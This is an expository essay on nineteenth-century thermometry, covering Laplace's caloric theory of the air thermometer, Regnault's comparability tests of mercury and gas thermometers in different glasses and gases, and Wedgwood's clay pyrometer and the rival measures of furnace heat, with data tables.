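The straight line comes from the assumption about emission and absorption. The pressure equation can be written as *P* = *K*₁*ρ* × (*ρc*²). By Boyle's law, *P* is proportional to *ρ* at constant temperature, so *ρc*² must also be constant. Temperature is therefore some function of *ρc*², but Boyle's law does not determine which function. If temperature were proportional to the cube root of *ρc*², gases would still obey Boyle's law and all expand by the same fraction, but Dalton's cube-root rule would be correct.

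Laplace could reply that he had defined temperature as the density of caloric between molecules, which left no freedom to choose a different function. But nobody could measure that density, and only assumed rates of emission and absorption linked it to anything an experimenter could observe. Laplace had given the unknown *X* of the nomic problem a physical description, but the law connecting it to the observable *Y* was still an assumption.

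### Why later agreement does not prove Laplace right

Whewell complained more generally that Laplace made too many assumptions for the number of laws they explained. In Whewell's view, a theory can be confirmed by explaining something its inventor had not set out to explain, and he found no such success here. Laplace derived laws that experimenters already knew, and he needed still more assumptions to deal with latent heat. According to Freundlich, Laplace also failed to work the theory out in terms of forces, and physicists gradually gave it up.

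Laplace's conclusion lasted much longer. Physicists still use *PV* = *KT* for thin gases, but they now attribute the pressure to molecules striking the walls and relate temperature to the energy of the molecules' motion. Under Thomson's definition of absolute temperature, which came about thirty years after Laplace's argument, an air thermometer is also very nearly correct and needs only small corrections.

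Laplace had not shown the air thermometer to be right, because a false theory can lead to a true conclusion, and nobody in 1821 had an independent way to check his conclusion. Physicists at the time also could not tell which of his assumptions would last. One turned out to be nearly correct. Molecules in a thin gas attract one another only weakly, which is why different gases expand almost equally. But the linear scale depended on his account of how molecules exchange caloric, which later physicists rejected entirely.

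Anyone who trusted the air thermometer because of Laplace's theory would have lost that reason when the theory was abandoned. As confidence in theories of heat declined, Regnault looked for a way to judge thermometers without relying on any such theory.

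## Regnault's tests of mercury and gas thermometers

Henri Victor Regnault came to the problem through work on steam engines. The French minister of public works, on a proposal from the state's central commission on steam engines, ordered him to establish the laws and numerical data that engineers need to calculate how these engines perform. He reported the work in *Relation des expériences entreprises par ordre de M. le Ministre*, published in three volumes and an atlas of plates between 1847 and 1870. He made his case for the air thermometer in the fourth memoir of 1847.

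Regnault was born in 1810 and entered the École polytechnique in 1830. The Académie des sciences' *Éloge historique* credits him with a remarkable capacity for work and very skilful hands. He already knew the literature on thermometers. The topics in his thesis for the Paris Faculty of Sciences, *Programme de physique sur la mesure des températures*, included the comparison of mercury and air thermometers and the inexactness of Dalton's law that a body's capacity for heat grows in proportion to its volume.

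Engineers wanted tables of steam pressure at each temperature. Whewell estimated that the pressure of steam in contact with water increases twelvefold between 100° and 200°. This is an average of 2.5% per degree, so a difference of 1.5° between two thermometers at 200° would change the pressure in the table by almost 4%. Experimenters could also choose the thermometer's law of expansion to fit the steam measurements. Whewell reports that J. S. Russell, in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, got the best fit by supposing that mercury and steam both expand by a constant ratio for equal steps of true temperature. Choosing both laws together in this way leaves no separate test of either.

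Theories of heat offered little help by then. In *Cours de physique*, his École polytechnique lectures, published by his students, Verdet wrote that the caloric theories had never led to a new phenomenon and conflicted with the laws of how heat spreads. He thought that until the recent study of heat engines, physicists could only set out observed facts. Regnault therefore looked for a test of thermometers that did not depend on what heat is.

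### Comparing thermometers without knowing the temperature

Regnault compared thermometers with one another, whereas De Luc had compared a thermometer with a temperature he had calculated. Chang explains the reasoning in a passage that NYU reproduces. A thermometer that gives true temperatures must at least give the same reading whenever the circumstances are the same. Similarly, if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other, a requirement called comparability.

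The requirement rests on the assumption that a bath has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. If two properly built and marked mercury thermometers in the same bath read 354° and 360°, at least one of them is wrong, so proper construction is not enough to make a mercury thermometer accurate. Granados Mateo calls comparability a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity.

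An experimenter can apply this test without solving the problem of nomic measurement. Let θ be the state of the bath, whatever number we eventually give it, and suppose one thermometer reads *a*(θ) and another reads *b*(θ). Regnault only needed to see whether *a*(θ) and *b*(θ) were equal, whereas De Luc needed to know θ to judge either thermometer. The bath can be losing heat, provided that both thermometers are in it together and it is well stirred.

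The strength of the test depends on what the experimenter changes. Two thermometers that the same maker copied from one pattern will probably agree, so their agreement is weak evidence about the type. Regnault changed features that a maker can choose freely and that ought not to affect the temperature reading, such as the kind of glass in a mercury thermometer and the density of the air in an air thermometer. A type that fails the test cannot be right as it stands, but one that passes may still be wrong.

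### The constant-volume air thermometer

An air thermometer can show temperature either by the volume of air at constant pressure or by its pressure at constant volume. Volume is awkward to use. Gay-Lussac had trapped air behind a short plug of mercury in a narrow tube and watched the plug move. According to Wyatt Randall's introduction to the book by Dalton and colleagues, Magnus and Regnault both tried to repeat this and found that the plug did not fully close the tube, so air leaked past it.

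In the usual constant-pressure thermometer, part of the air leaves the hot bulb as it expands and collects in a cooler part of the apparatus. In a constant-volume thermometer, almost all the air stays in the bulb. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev later objected that in Regnault's constant-pressure experiments only about two thirds of the air was at the temperature of the steam.

Randall credits the constant-volume instrument to the Swedish physicist Fredrik Rudberg, who was trying to find the melting points of lead, tin and antimony with an air thermometer. When Rudberg used Gay-Lussac's figure of 37.5% for the expansion of air, glass seemed to expand far more at high temperatures than its behaviour at ordinary temperatures suggested. He measured the expansion of air again by two methods and got between 36.4% and 36.5%, which showed that the apparent anomaly in glass came from an error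 in the figure for air.

The air thermometer consists of a glass bulb filled with dry air, joined by a thin tube to one arm of a U-shaped tube of mercury.

1. He packs the bulb in melting ice and adjusts the mercury until the column nearer the bulb stands at a fixed mark. The difference in height between the two columns, combined with the barometer reading, gives the pressure of the air, *P*₀.
2. He surrounds the bulb with steam from water boiling at the normal pressure of 760 millimetres of mercury. The warmer air pushes the near column away from the mark. He adds mercury to the other arm until the column returns to the mark, so that the air again fills its original space, and reads the new pressure, *P*₁₀₀.
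3. He puts the bulb in the bath whose temperature he wants, brings the mercury back to the mark and reads the pressure *P*.

The temperature is then

*t* = 100 × (*P* − *P*₀) / (*P*₁₀₀ − *P*₀).

This is two-point calibration with pressure in place of the height of a column, and it still assumes that pressure rises in a straight line with temperature. *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century textbook on measuring heat, credits the French physicist Claude Pouillet with the idea of using the gas law to define temperature without first checking it against a mercury thermometer. Regnault studied the method in detail.

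The formula would be exact if the bulb never changed size, but the bulb expands as it warms, which gives the air more room and lowers its pressure. The experimenter has to correct for this expansion. One of Regnault's thermometers had a pressure of 762.75 mm in melting ice and 1,696.86 mm in the hottest bath. If the air gains 0.003665 of its original pressure per degree, Regnault's mean figure, the uncorrected temperature is about 334°. Regnault gave 339.68°. A 0.9% increase in the bulb's volume between the ice and the hottest bath would account for the difference.

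To make this correction, the experimenter must know how much the glass expands. Verdet describes a method based on a principle of Boyle's. If a hot column and a cold column of mercury balance each other, their heights are inversely proportional to their densities, regardless of the vessels that hold them. The ratio of the heights therefore gives the expansion of the mercury alone. The experimenter can then fill a glass bulb with mercury, heat it and weigh what overflows. Because the bulb expands too, less mercury overflows than the mercury's expansion alone would produce, and the difference gives the expansion of the glass.

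Regnault had already used five forms of apparatus to measure the expansion of air between the fixed points. Randall reports that fifty determinations with four of these forms ranged from 36.55% to 36.75%. Magnus's eight determinations, all by one method, ranged from 36.50% to 36.79%.

### Mercury in different kinds of glass

Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from several kinds of glass, each marked at the same two fixed points. Chang prints the readings, and the table below follows the version in NYU. Each column heading gives the air thermometer's reading in the same surroundings.

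| Air thermometer | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 100.00 | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 100.00 | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 100.00 | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 100.00 | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

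*High Temperatures* gives the same figures, expressed as differences from the air thermometer, but calls the fourth glass Bohemian instead of Swedish and adds a reading of 303.50° for green glass at 300°. The two sources agree on crystal and ordinary glass at every temperature.

The mercury thermometers disagreed more as the temperature rose. Between 0° and 100°, the highest and lowest readings differed by at most 0.30°, according to *High Temperatures*. The difference was 0.6° at 150°, 1.55° at 200° and almost 3° at 250°. When the air thermometer read 350°, the mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.50° and the one made of ordinary glass read 354.00°.

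The mercury thermometers fail this test whether or not air gives the true temperature. The table uses the air thermometer only to identify the surroundings, so it just has to give the same figure whenever the surroundings are the same. Replacing 350 at the head of the last column with 340 or 400 would leave the two mercury readings 6.5 degrees apart.

Mercury thermometers disagree because of their glass. Verdet's students could see the effect of the glass in a simple demonstration. When a narrow-necked flask of coloured liquid is plunged into hot water, the liquid in the neck first drops, because the flask warms before the liquid does and its capacity grows. The liquid then warms and rises, because it expands more than the glass. The column in a mercury thermometer therefore shows the expansion of the mercury less the expansion of its container.

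Let *m*(θ) be the fraction by which the mercury has expanded since the instrument was in melting ice, and *g*(θ) the fraction by which the glass container has grown. The thermometer's reading is then, very nearly,

*t* = 100 × [*m*(θ) − *g*(θ)] / [*m*(100) − *g*(100)],

where 100 in the denominator means the state of boiling water. Calibration removes some of the effect of the glass. If mercury and glass both expanded in fixed proportion to each other, *g* would cancel out of the formula, and it would not matter that one glass expands more than another. The readings differ because crystal and ordinary glass do not keep in proportion. They follow different curves above 100°, and marking the tube at two points cannot correct for the shape of a curve.

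A small difference in the glass is enough to make two mercury thermometers disagree by several degrees. Between the fixed points, mercury expands by about 1.8% and an ordinary glass container by about 0.25%, so the column shows only about six sevenths of the mercury's expansion. Each degree on the scale corresponds to about 1/6,500 of the mercury's volume. Two thermometers will therefore disagree by 6.5 degrees if the capacities of their containers differ by one part in a thousand beyond what the calibration has allowed for.

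The same fact helps with the earlier dispute over how far mercury and air thermometers diverge. Dulong and Petit had found a gap of more than 7° at about 300°, and Magnus found nearly the same. Randall says that Regnault found the two instruments in agreement up to about 250° and mercury about 3° higher at 350°. Those figures are roughly right for ordinary glass, but with crystal, mercury was 3° higher at 250° and more than 10° higher at 350°. At 300° on the air thermometer, even mercury in crystal was less than 6° higher, a smaller gap than the earlier figures. Still, Regnault's results show that the gap depends on the glass.

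Mercury thermometers made of ordinary glass agree well with the air thermometer up to 250°, partly by luck. Mercury and glass both expand faster as they get hotter, and in ordinary glass the two effects nearly cancel, so the thermometer reads 0.3° too low at 200° and 0.05° too high at 250° by the air scale. At 350° the mercury's effect is much larger, and the reading is 4° too high.

A defender of mercury could remove the 6.5-degree disagreement by treating each kind of glass as a separate type of thermometer and having makers agree on ordinary glass. Makers would then have to reproduce that glass so exactly that its expansion at 350° did not vary by even a few parts in ten thousand. They would also have no reason to prefer ordinary glass to crystal, except perhaps that ordinary-glass thermometers agree more closely with air thermometers.

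### Air at different densities

Air expands by about 36.7% between the fixed points, while its glass container expands by 0.25%. The glass therefore reduces the measured effect by less than a hundredth, compared with a seventh in a mercury thermometer. An error of one part in a thousand in the container's capacity changes a mercury reading by 6.5 degrees, but changes an air reading near 340° by only about 0.6 of a degree.

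Regnault knew of another way air thermometers might disagree. The law that all gases expand equally, which Laplace had tried to derive, was not exact, and even air did not always expand by the same fraction. *High Temperatures* gives Regnault's results for air at constant volume, where the starting pressure indicates how much air he had put in the bulb.

| Pressure at 0°, in mm of mercury | Rise in pressure from 0° to 100° |
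|---|---|
| 266 | 36.56% |
| 760 | 36.65% |
| 1,692 | 36.89% |
| 3,655 | 37.09% |

Dense air gains slightly more pressure per degree than thin air. If an experimenter used a single coefficient for the first and last of these samples, they would differ by almost 5 degrees at 340°. The experimenter can avoid this by calibrating each thermometer separately at the two fixed points, which removes any difference that stays constant from one degree to the next. According to *High Temperatures*, the rest of the scale will then agree if neither sample's coefficient changes with temperature, even if the two coefficients differ. Strictly, it would also agree if both coefficients changed in the same way. Regnault therefore had to find out whether air at different densities would follow the same curve above 100°.

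Regnault put two air thermometers, one with more air than the other, in the same surroundings. The table, based on material from NYU, gives their readings in degrees centigrade.

| Air at 762.75 mm at 0° | Air at 583.07 mm at 0° | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 95.57 | 95.57 | 0.00 |
| 155.99 | 155.82 | +0.17 |
| 212.25 | 212.27 | −0.02 |
| 239.17 | 239.21 | −0.04 |
| 281.07 | 280.85 | +0.22 |
| 339.68 | 339.39 | +0.29 |

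NYU prints the last two differences with a minus sign, but subtracting the readings gives positive values because the thermometer with denser air read higher.

This matters when one compares the result with another of Regnault's tests, which *High Temperatures* reports. The pressures at 0° were 751 mm and 1,486 mm, so one bulb held about twice as much air as the other. The thinner air read 156.18°, 259.50° and 324.33°. The denser air read 156.19°, 259.41° and 324.20°, which is lower by 0.09° and 0.13° at the two higher temperatures. If the minus signs in the first test were correct, the denser air would have read lower near the top of the scale in both tests, and one might suspect a real effect of density. With the correct signs, the differences near the top of the scale have opposite signs in the two tests, as they would if they came from small experimental errors.

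Regnault put the limit of error in his experiments at about 0.2°. The largest difference in the first test was 0.29°, a little above that limit, and all the differences in the second test were below it. Mercury thermometers made of crystal and ordinary glass differed by 6.5° at about the same temperatures, more than twenty times the largest disagreement between the air thermometers.

### Hydrogen, carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide

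Regnault also compared air with other gases, in thermometers that all started at atmospheric pressure. *High Temperatures* gives these readings for hydrogen and carbon dioxide.

| Air | Hydrogen | Difference | Air | Carbon dioxide | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141.75 | 141.91 | −0.16 | 159.78 | 160.00 | −0.22 |
| 228.87 | 228.88 | −0.01 | 267.35 | 267.45 | −0.10 |
| 325.40 | 325.21 | +0.19 | 322.8 | 322.9 | −0.1 |

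Carbon dioxide is a stronger test than hydrogen of whether different gas thermometers agree. Hydrogen and air have almost the same coefficient, so one would expect their thermometers to agree closely. The pressure of carbon dioxide at constant volume rises by 36.88% between the fixed points, clearly more than air's 36.65%, yet once Regnault had marked each instrument at those points, the carbon dioxide and air thermometers agreed to within about 0.2°.

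There is some doubt about the hydrogen figures. Randall notes that Regnault, in his comparison of gas thermometers, mentions a coefficient for hydrogen smaller than any he recorded in his experiments. Lord Kelvin, as Thomson later became, thought this was probably a mistake. A coefficient too small by one part in a thousand raises a reading near 325° by about 0.3°, more than the largest difference in the hydrogen column. If Regnault only misreported the coefficient he used, the readings are unaffected.

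Regnault concluded that his measurements gave no reason to prefer one of these gases to another, and he adopted air as the standard. One gas, however, behaved differently from the rest. NYU calls it "sulfuric acid", which cannot be right, since sulphuric acid is not a gas at the temperature of melting ice. *High Temperatures* calls it sulphurous acid, an old name for sulphur dioxide. The table, which also follows NYU, compares this gas with air.

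| Air | Sulphur dioxide | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 97.56 | 97.56 | 0.00 |
| 137.24 | 136.78 | +0.46 |
| 195.42 | 194.21 | +1.21 |
| 228.16 | 226.59 | +1.57 |
| 260.84 | 258.75 | +2.09 |
| 320.68 | 317.73 | +2.95 |

These differences grow steadily, and above 250° they are twenty to thirty times as large as those for carbon dioxide at similar temperatures, so experimental error cannot explain them. *High Temperatures* also reports that, by the air scale, the average expansion of sulphur dioxide falls as the range gets longer, from 0.0037999 per degree between 0° and 185° to 0.0037923 between 0° and 257°. In later measurements by the French physicist Émile Amagat, which Randall summarises, the gas's expansion per degree fell from 0.00394 at 25° to 0.003757 at 100° and 0.003685 at 250°.

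The sulphur dioxide thermometer read too low by the air scale because its maker set the size of its degree between 0° and 100°, where the gas gains more pressure per degree than it does at higher temperatures. Above 100°, the pressure therefore rises by less than one marked degree for each degree on the air scale.

The comparison shows only that the sulphur dioxide thermometer disagreed with the air thermometer. Testing comparability would require two sulphur dioxide thermometers containing different amounts of gas, which could in principle agree with each other and still differ from the air thermometer by 3 degrees.

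They would probably have failed. Regnault's coefficient of expansion for sulphur dioxide at constant pressure was 0.003902 at 760 mm and 0.003980 at 980 mm, while air's was 0.003671 at 760 mm. Sulphur dioxide behaves more like air as its density falls. If its disagreement with air shrinks in proportion to its density, a thermometer with half as much sulphur dioxide would read only about 1.5° below air at 320°, and so about 1.5° above the one in the table. That difference is several times the experimental error. This is an inference from the coefficients, and Regnault's readings against air do not establish it.

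Unlike the other gases, sulphur dioxide liquefies easily, at about −10° at ordinary pressure. *High Temperatures* distinguishes such gases from the "permanent" ones, which nineteenth-century chemists found hard or impossible to liquefy, and notes that the permanent gases have nearly equal coefficients. Sulphur dioxide's easy liquefaction is a reason to distrust it, similar to Biot's reason for distrusting liquids near their boiling points. Unlike comparability, this reason relies on an idea about why gases expand as they do.

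### The mercury thermometers inside the air thermometer

Regnault's air thermometer relied on mercury thermometers for a correction. The thin tube between the bulb and the mercury column also contained air, which was not at the bulb's temperature. To calculate the bulb's temperature, Regnault had to know how much of the air was in the tube, and this depended on the tube's temperature. He measured that temperature with ordinary mercury thermometers, although his own tests had discredited them. Chang asks what entitled him to do this.

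NYU lists four reasons from Chang. The tube held little air, so an error in its temperature would have little effect. Mercury thermometers are not badly inaccurate at the low temperatures of the tube. Mercury and air thermometers are comparable between 0° and 100°, and somewhat above. Finally, Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, not justifying how he had reached them.

One can check the first of these reasons with some arithmetic. Let *V* be the volume of the bulb and *v* the volume of the tube, and let *t* and τ be their temperatures. Leaving aside the expansion of the glass, the amount of air in the instrument is proportional to

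*P* × [*V* / (273 + *t*) + *v* / (273 + τ)],

and this amount does not change during the experiment. Suppose that the tube has a hundredth of the volume of the bulb, that it is at 20°, and that the bulb is at 340°. Suppose also that the mercury thermometer beside the tube is wrong by 0.3°, the largest disagreement that Regnault found between mercury thermometers below 100°. The calculated temperature of the bulb is then wrong by about 0.01°. The error has shrunk to a twenty-fifth of its size, and it is much smaller than the differences of 0.2° or 0.3° that Regnault could detect.

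This answers the objection, because Regnault only needed mercury thermometers to be roughly right near room temperature, where thermometers made of different glass gave almost the same reading. He did not need them to be right at 350°, where they had failed.

The fourth reason is weaker than the other three. An error in τ shifts the calculated temperature of the bulb by an amount that depends on the sizes and temperatures of the bulb and tube, but not on how much air they contain. If two air thermometers have tubes of the same relative size and the experimenter makes the same error in τ for both, their readings shift by the same amount and still agree. The comparison at two densities therefore could not reveal the error, which is harmless because it is small.

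The correction for the glass bulb has a similar difficulty. If both bulbs are of the same glass and the experimenter overestimates its expansion by a thousandth of the bulb's volume, both thermometers read about 0.6° too high near 340°. This error is twice the largest difference in Regnault's density test, but it would not appear in that test. Finding it would require comparing air thermometers with bulbs of different glass, or carefully measuring the expansion of each bulb separately.

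The glass correction is also slightly circular, since the experimenter needs the temperature of the bath to know how far the glass has expanded, and needs the expansion to find the temperature. An error of one degree in the temperature he uses to look up the expansion changes the result by about 0.02°. If he calculates the correction starting from the uncorrected 334°, he gets a figure within about 0.1° of the final one, and repeating the calculation removes nearly all of the remaining difference.

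### What Regnault claimed

Regnault concluded from the density tests, "with all certainty", that air thermometers remain "perfectly comparable" when the density of the air inside them varies. He also called the air thermometer "the only measuring instrument that one could employ with confidence" for high temperatures, and said he would use no other above 100°.

The limit of 100° follows from Regnault's results. Below 100°, the mercury thermometers differed by at most 0.3°, and a mercury thermometer is much easier to use than a gas thermometer. Above 100°, the reading depended on the type of glass.

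Regnault did not claim to have shown that air expands uniformly with temperature, and his tests did not establish this, as NYU points out in notes on a later chapter of Chang's book. As with Gay-Lussac's pair of tubes, two air thermometers could agree perfectly and both be several degrees out at the middle of the scale. Regnault claimed that air thermometers could all be right, but that mercury thermometers, taken as one type, could not all be.

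This was enough for the steam-engine commission's purposes. An engineer who reads in a table that steam has a certain pressure at 200° can reproduce that temperature with another air thermometer, without knowing what kind of glass Regnault used or how much air was in his bulb. With a mercury thermometer, he would have to know the kind of glass. Whewell had favoured the air thermometer for measuring steam because he expected it to give simple laws, but Regnault's argument for it does not depend on that.

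By the time of Verdet's lectures, physicists had replaced mercury with air in all exact research. Mercury thermometers remained in use because air thermometers are large and hard to handle, but experimenters converted their readings to the air scale. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, written after Thomson had published his absolute scale, states that temperatures above 150° or 200° could still be measured to within 3° or 4° only with an air thermometer or a mercury thermometer that had been compared with one.

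Verdet defined temperature for his students as a number that is the same for two bodies in thermal equilibrium and larger for the body that gives heat to the other. He noted that infinitely many sets of numbers have these properties, and he chose the air scale as a convention. He told his students that the word "temperature" had no mysterious meaning that later science might uncover. He warned that studying expansion on the air scale means comparing other substances with air, so there is no reason to expect simple laws from it.

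Regnault's comparisons stop at about 340°. Iron, glass and porcelain need much hotter fires, and people in those trades had wanted to measure the temperatures of those fires since well before the 1840s. Without Regnault's tests, they had been choosing between instruments that gave very different readings.

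## Wedgwood's clay pyrometer and the rival measures of furnace heat

Mercury boils at about 357 °C, so a mercury thermometer is no use in a kiln. Regnault's comparisons of air thermometers ended near 340 °C, but potters, glassmakers and iron founders worked at 1,000 °C and above. Nobody had tested any instrument for comparability at those temperatures, and most workmen judged a fire by eye, as a red, a bright red or a white heat.

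The Staffordshire potter Josiah Wedgwood found these terms too vague for repeating an experiment, so he recorded where each trial piece had stood in the kiln. This was not much better. In his 1782 paper *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees*, he wrote that pieces from the top of the kiln in one firing were often no hotter than pieces from the middle in another.

### Clay pieces and a tapering gauge

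Wedgwood first tried to measure furnace heat by the colour of fired clay. He mixed clay with iron oxide, heated the pieces for nearly sixty hours and took them out at intervals, getting a series of colours from flesh through chocolate to almost black. He gave this up as a general method because people see colours differently and cannot describe them exactly.

He then turned to shrinkage. Clay starts to shrink at a low red heat and keeps shrinking as the fire gets hotter, until it begins to turn to glass. The shrinkage is permanent, so the potter can measure the piece after it cools. Wedgwood's gauge was a pair of brass rulers 24 inches long, half an inch apart at one end and three tenths of an inch apart at the other, with 240 equal divisions along the side. An unfired piece just fits the wide end. After firing, it slides further in, and the division where it stops gives the temperature it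 was fired at, in degrees Wedgwood (°W).

The channel narrows by 1/1,200 of an inch per division, which is 1/600 of the width of an unfired piece, so a piece that reads 27 °W has shrunk by 4.5%. Zero was a red heat visible in daylight, and the hottest furnace Wedgwood had at the time reached 160 °W. He found that brass melts at 21 °W, although brass founders took their fires to 140 °W and beyond. He also found that one glassworks melted flint glass at 114 °W and another at 70 °W.

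Wedgwood assumed that equal amounts of shrinkage mark equal steps of temperature. Chaldecott, in *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)*, compares this with a modern curve for English china clay, which is far from straight between 600 and 1,000 °C. The shrinkage also depends on how long the clay stays hot. To test for this effect, Wedgwood dropped one piece a minute into a red-hot crucible for forty minutes, then removed them all together three minutes after the last went in. He concluded that three minutes was enough for the full shrinkage, but he could not hold a fire steady long enough to see the slow change. An instrument that combines heat and time may still suit a potter who wants to repeat a firing, but it does not measure temperature alone.

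### The silver bridge

Wedgwood's degrees had no connection with Fahrenheit's, because his clay began to shrink only at temperatures where mercury thermometers no longer worked. In *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), Wedgwood connected the two scales using a piece of silver, which expands at every temperature up to its melting point. He measured the silver's expansion in a second tapering gauge, made of clay and charcoal because that mixture expands very little.

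1. He set the silver's zero at 50 °F. In boiling water, at 212 °F, it had expanded by 8 divisions, or one for every 20¼ °F.
2. At the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600 °F, it had expanded by 27½ divisions, or one for every 20 °F. He adopted 20.
3. He put the silver and some clay pieces together in a large enamelling oven at a low red heat. The silver stood at 66 divisions and the clay at 2¼ °W. The silver reading converts to 66 × 20 + 50 = 1,370 °F.
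4. In a hotter fire the silver stood at 92 divisions, or 1,890 °F, and the clay at 6¼ °W.

Four Wedgwood degrees therefore covered 520 Fahrenheit degrees, so each was worth 130, and 0 °W fell at 1,077½ °F. The conversion is

°F = 1,077.5 + 130 × °W.

Copper melted at 27 °W, which converts to 1,077.5 + 3,510 = 4,587.5 °F, compared with the modern value of 1,984 °F. Cast iron melted at 130 °W, which converts to almost 18,000 °F, hotter than the surface of the Sun. The modern value is between 2,100 and 2,190 °F.

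Wedgwood pushed a solid block of silver along the gauge in an oven that he put at 1,890 °F, but silver melts at 1,763 °F, so his figure for the oven must have been too high. Chaldecott thinks that silver's expansion per degree may have risen by 12% or more over the range, which would make the silver reading too high. Wedgwood's figure for boiling mercury was also wrong; the true value is about 675 °F. Correcting only that figure would have made his results worse, because each silver division would have been worth 22.7 °F and copper's melting point would have come out at about 5,200 °F.

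Most of the error at high temperatures arose because Wedgwood compared clay with silver over only four of his degrees and applied the resulting conversion to 160. On modern values, the melting points of silver (28 °W) and cast iron (130 °W) are only about 400 °F apart, so a Wedgwood degree in that range equalled about 4 °F, not 130 °F.

### Clay from the next pit

In 1782 Wedgwood offered the Royal Society enough of his Cornish clay bed "to supply the world with thermometer-pieces for numerous ages". Four years later, he reported in *Additional Observations on Making a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* that clay from a pit next to the first, at the same depth, shrank differently. So did clay from other parts of the same field and from the rest of Cornwall as far as Land's End.

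Even pieces from a single batch had disagreed. Wedgwood traced this to the pressing, since the more a workman compressed the clay, the less it shrank in the fire. He changed the press and made the pieces cylindrical. He also added alumina, which he extracted from alum, to the new clay and adjusted the amount until the mixture shrank like the original. The clay had failed the test of comparability, because later pieces matched earlier ones only after this careful adjustment.

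The tuning was not perfect. Other users found that silver melted at 22 °W, not 28, a difference of 780 °F on Wedgwood's own conversion. According to Chaldecott, the chemist James Hall blamed a difference between batches of clay. French chemists could not easily get Wedgwood's pieces during the wars with Britain and tried to make their own, using an analysis that a journal had wrongly attributed to the chemist Louis-Nicolas Vauquelin. Their pieces worked badly, and they lost confidence in the instrument.

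The clay also put some metals in the wrong order. It showed copper melting 1 °W below silver, although copper actually melts more than 200 °F higher. Wedgwood had measured 32 or 33 °W for copper in the trial he thought most reliable, but he published the lower figure from tests with the assay master at the London Mint.

### What each rival assumed

Wedgwood and his critics both wanted a single series of degrees from the coldest freezing mixture to the hottest furnace. A strict operationalist such as Bridgman would say that clay shrinkage and mercury expansion define separate quantities, so Wedgwood had nothing to convert. According to NYU, Chang sets two conditions for extending a scale into a new range. The new standard has to fit whatever meaning the concept already has there and agree with the old standard wherever both work.

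The French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau measured heat by the expansion of platinum, using a bar less than two inches long that pushed a lever as it grew. Daniell, in *On a New Register-Pyrometer* (1830), notes that Guyton compared platinum with clay only up to the melting point of antimony, probably because platinum softens at red heat, and assumed uniform progress beyond that. Guyton cut the Wedgwood degree to 62½ °F and lowered the scale's zero to 517 °F. This broke the first of Chang's conditions, because Wedgwood's zero was a red heat visible in daylight and Guyton had put it below the melting point of lead, which does not glow when it melts.

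John Frederic Daniell, an English chemist, also used platinum but kept the delicate parts out of the fire. He put a bar of it in a tube of black-lead earthenware, where it pushed a porcelain marker forward as it expanded. The marker stayed in place when the instrument cooled, and Daniell then measured how far it had moved. He calibrated each tube in boiling mercury and assumed that the expansion continued at a known rate up to the melting points of the metals.

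Calorimetry measures the heat in a body instead of its length. The French chemists Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes put red-hot or molten metal into ice and worked out its temperature from how much ice it melted, or put it into water and measured how much the water warmed. Both calculations assume that the metal's specific heat is the same in the furnace as at ordinary temperatures. Wedgwood tried the ice method and got 22 grains of water from a hot piece of clay, then 12, then less than three drops. His block of ice had started below freezing and was refreezing the water. Lavoisier and Laplace, who invented the method, had warned against this, but Chaldecott found that the abstract Wedgwood had read left the warning out.

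An experimenter could also take a body from the fire, let it cool until a mercury thermometer could measure it, and calculate backwards. If the body takes twenty minutes to cool to 400 degrees above the room and ten more to reach 200, and its excess temperature always halves every ten minutes, it started at 1,600 degrees above the room. But if very hot bodies cool faster than this law allows, it started hotter. Whether the law holds also depends on the temperature scale. Dalton had counted it among the advantages of his own scale, and it cannot hold exactly on both his scale and the mercury one.

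Air thermometers needed a bulb that could withstand furnace heat. James Prinsep, assay master of the mint at Benares, made his of gold and used it to find the melting points of a series of alloys. In *On the Measurement of High Temperatures*, which he sent to the Royal Society in 1827, he thought that a full record of earlier work would consist mainly of "abortive attempts, if not of decided failures". Claude Pouillet used a platinum bulb in 1836. Both men assumed that air keeps expanding uniformly at furnace heat, at least a decade before Regnault had tested air thermometers even at 340 °C. Henri Sainte-Claire Deville later discovered that hot platinum lets gas through, which discredited Pouillet's method.

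The table gives melting points in degrees Fahrenheit, from NYU, Chaldecott and Daniell.

| Source and method | Silver | Copper | Gold | Cast iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood, clay | 4,717 | 4,587 | 5,237 | 17,977 |
| Guyton, clay revalued by platinum | 1,893 | 2,205 | 2,518 | 8,696 |
| Clément and Desormes, ice | – | – | – | 3,164 |
| Clément and Desormes, water | – | 2,294 | – | – |
| Daniell, platinum, 1821 | 2,233 | 2,548 | 2,590 | 3,479 |
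| Prinsep, air, 1827 | 1,830 | – | – | – |
| Daniell, platinum, 1830 | 1,873 | 1,996 | 2,016 | 2,786 |
| Pouillet, air, 1836 | 1,832 | – | 2,192 | 1,922–2,192 |
| Modern value | 1,763 | 1,984 | 1,948 | 2,100–2,190 |

### How far the rivals agreed

Chang argues that each standard Wedgwood's critics preferred was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. He is right that each method relied on a law that nobody had checked at furnace heat. Even at much lower temperatures, platinum and iron did not expand at a constant rate. Daniell quotes figures by Dulong and Petit showing that, measured against an air thermometer, platinum expanded about 4% more per degree between 360 and 572 °F than between the freezing and boiling points of water, and iron about 24% more.

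The early measurements agreed less closely than the critics thought. Daniell wrote that his results of 1821 agreed "very closely and satisfactorily" with those of Clément and Desormes, but they differed by about 250 °F for copper and 315 °F for cast iron. Both figures for cast iron were also far too high, Clément and Desormes's by about 1,000 °F and Daniell's by about 1,300 °F. By 1830 Daniell had improved his instrument, and his new figures were 550 °F lower for copper and nearly 700 °F lower for cast iron, which put them about 300 °F and 380 °F below those of Clément and Desormes.

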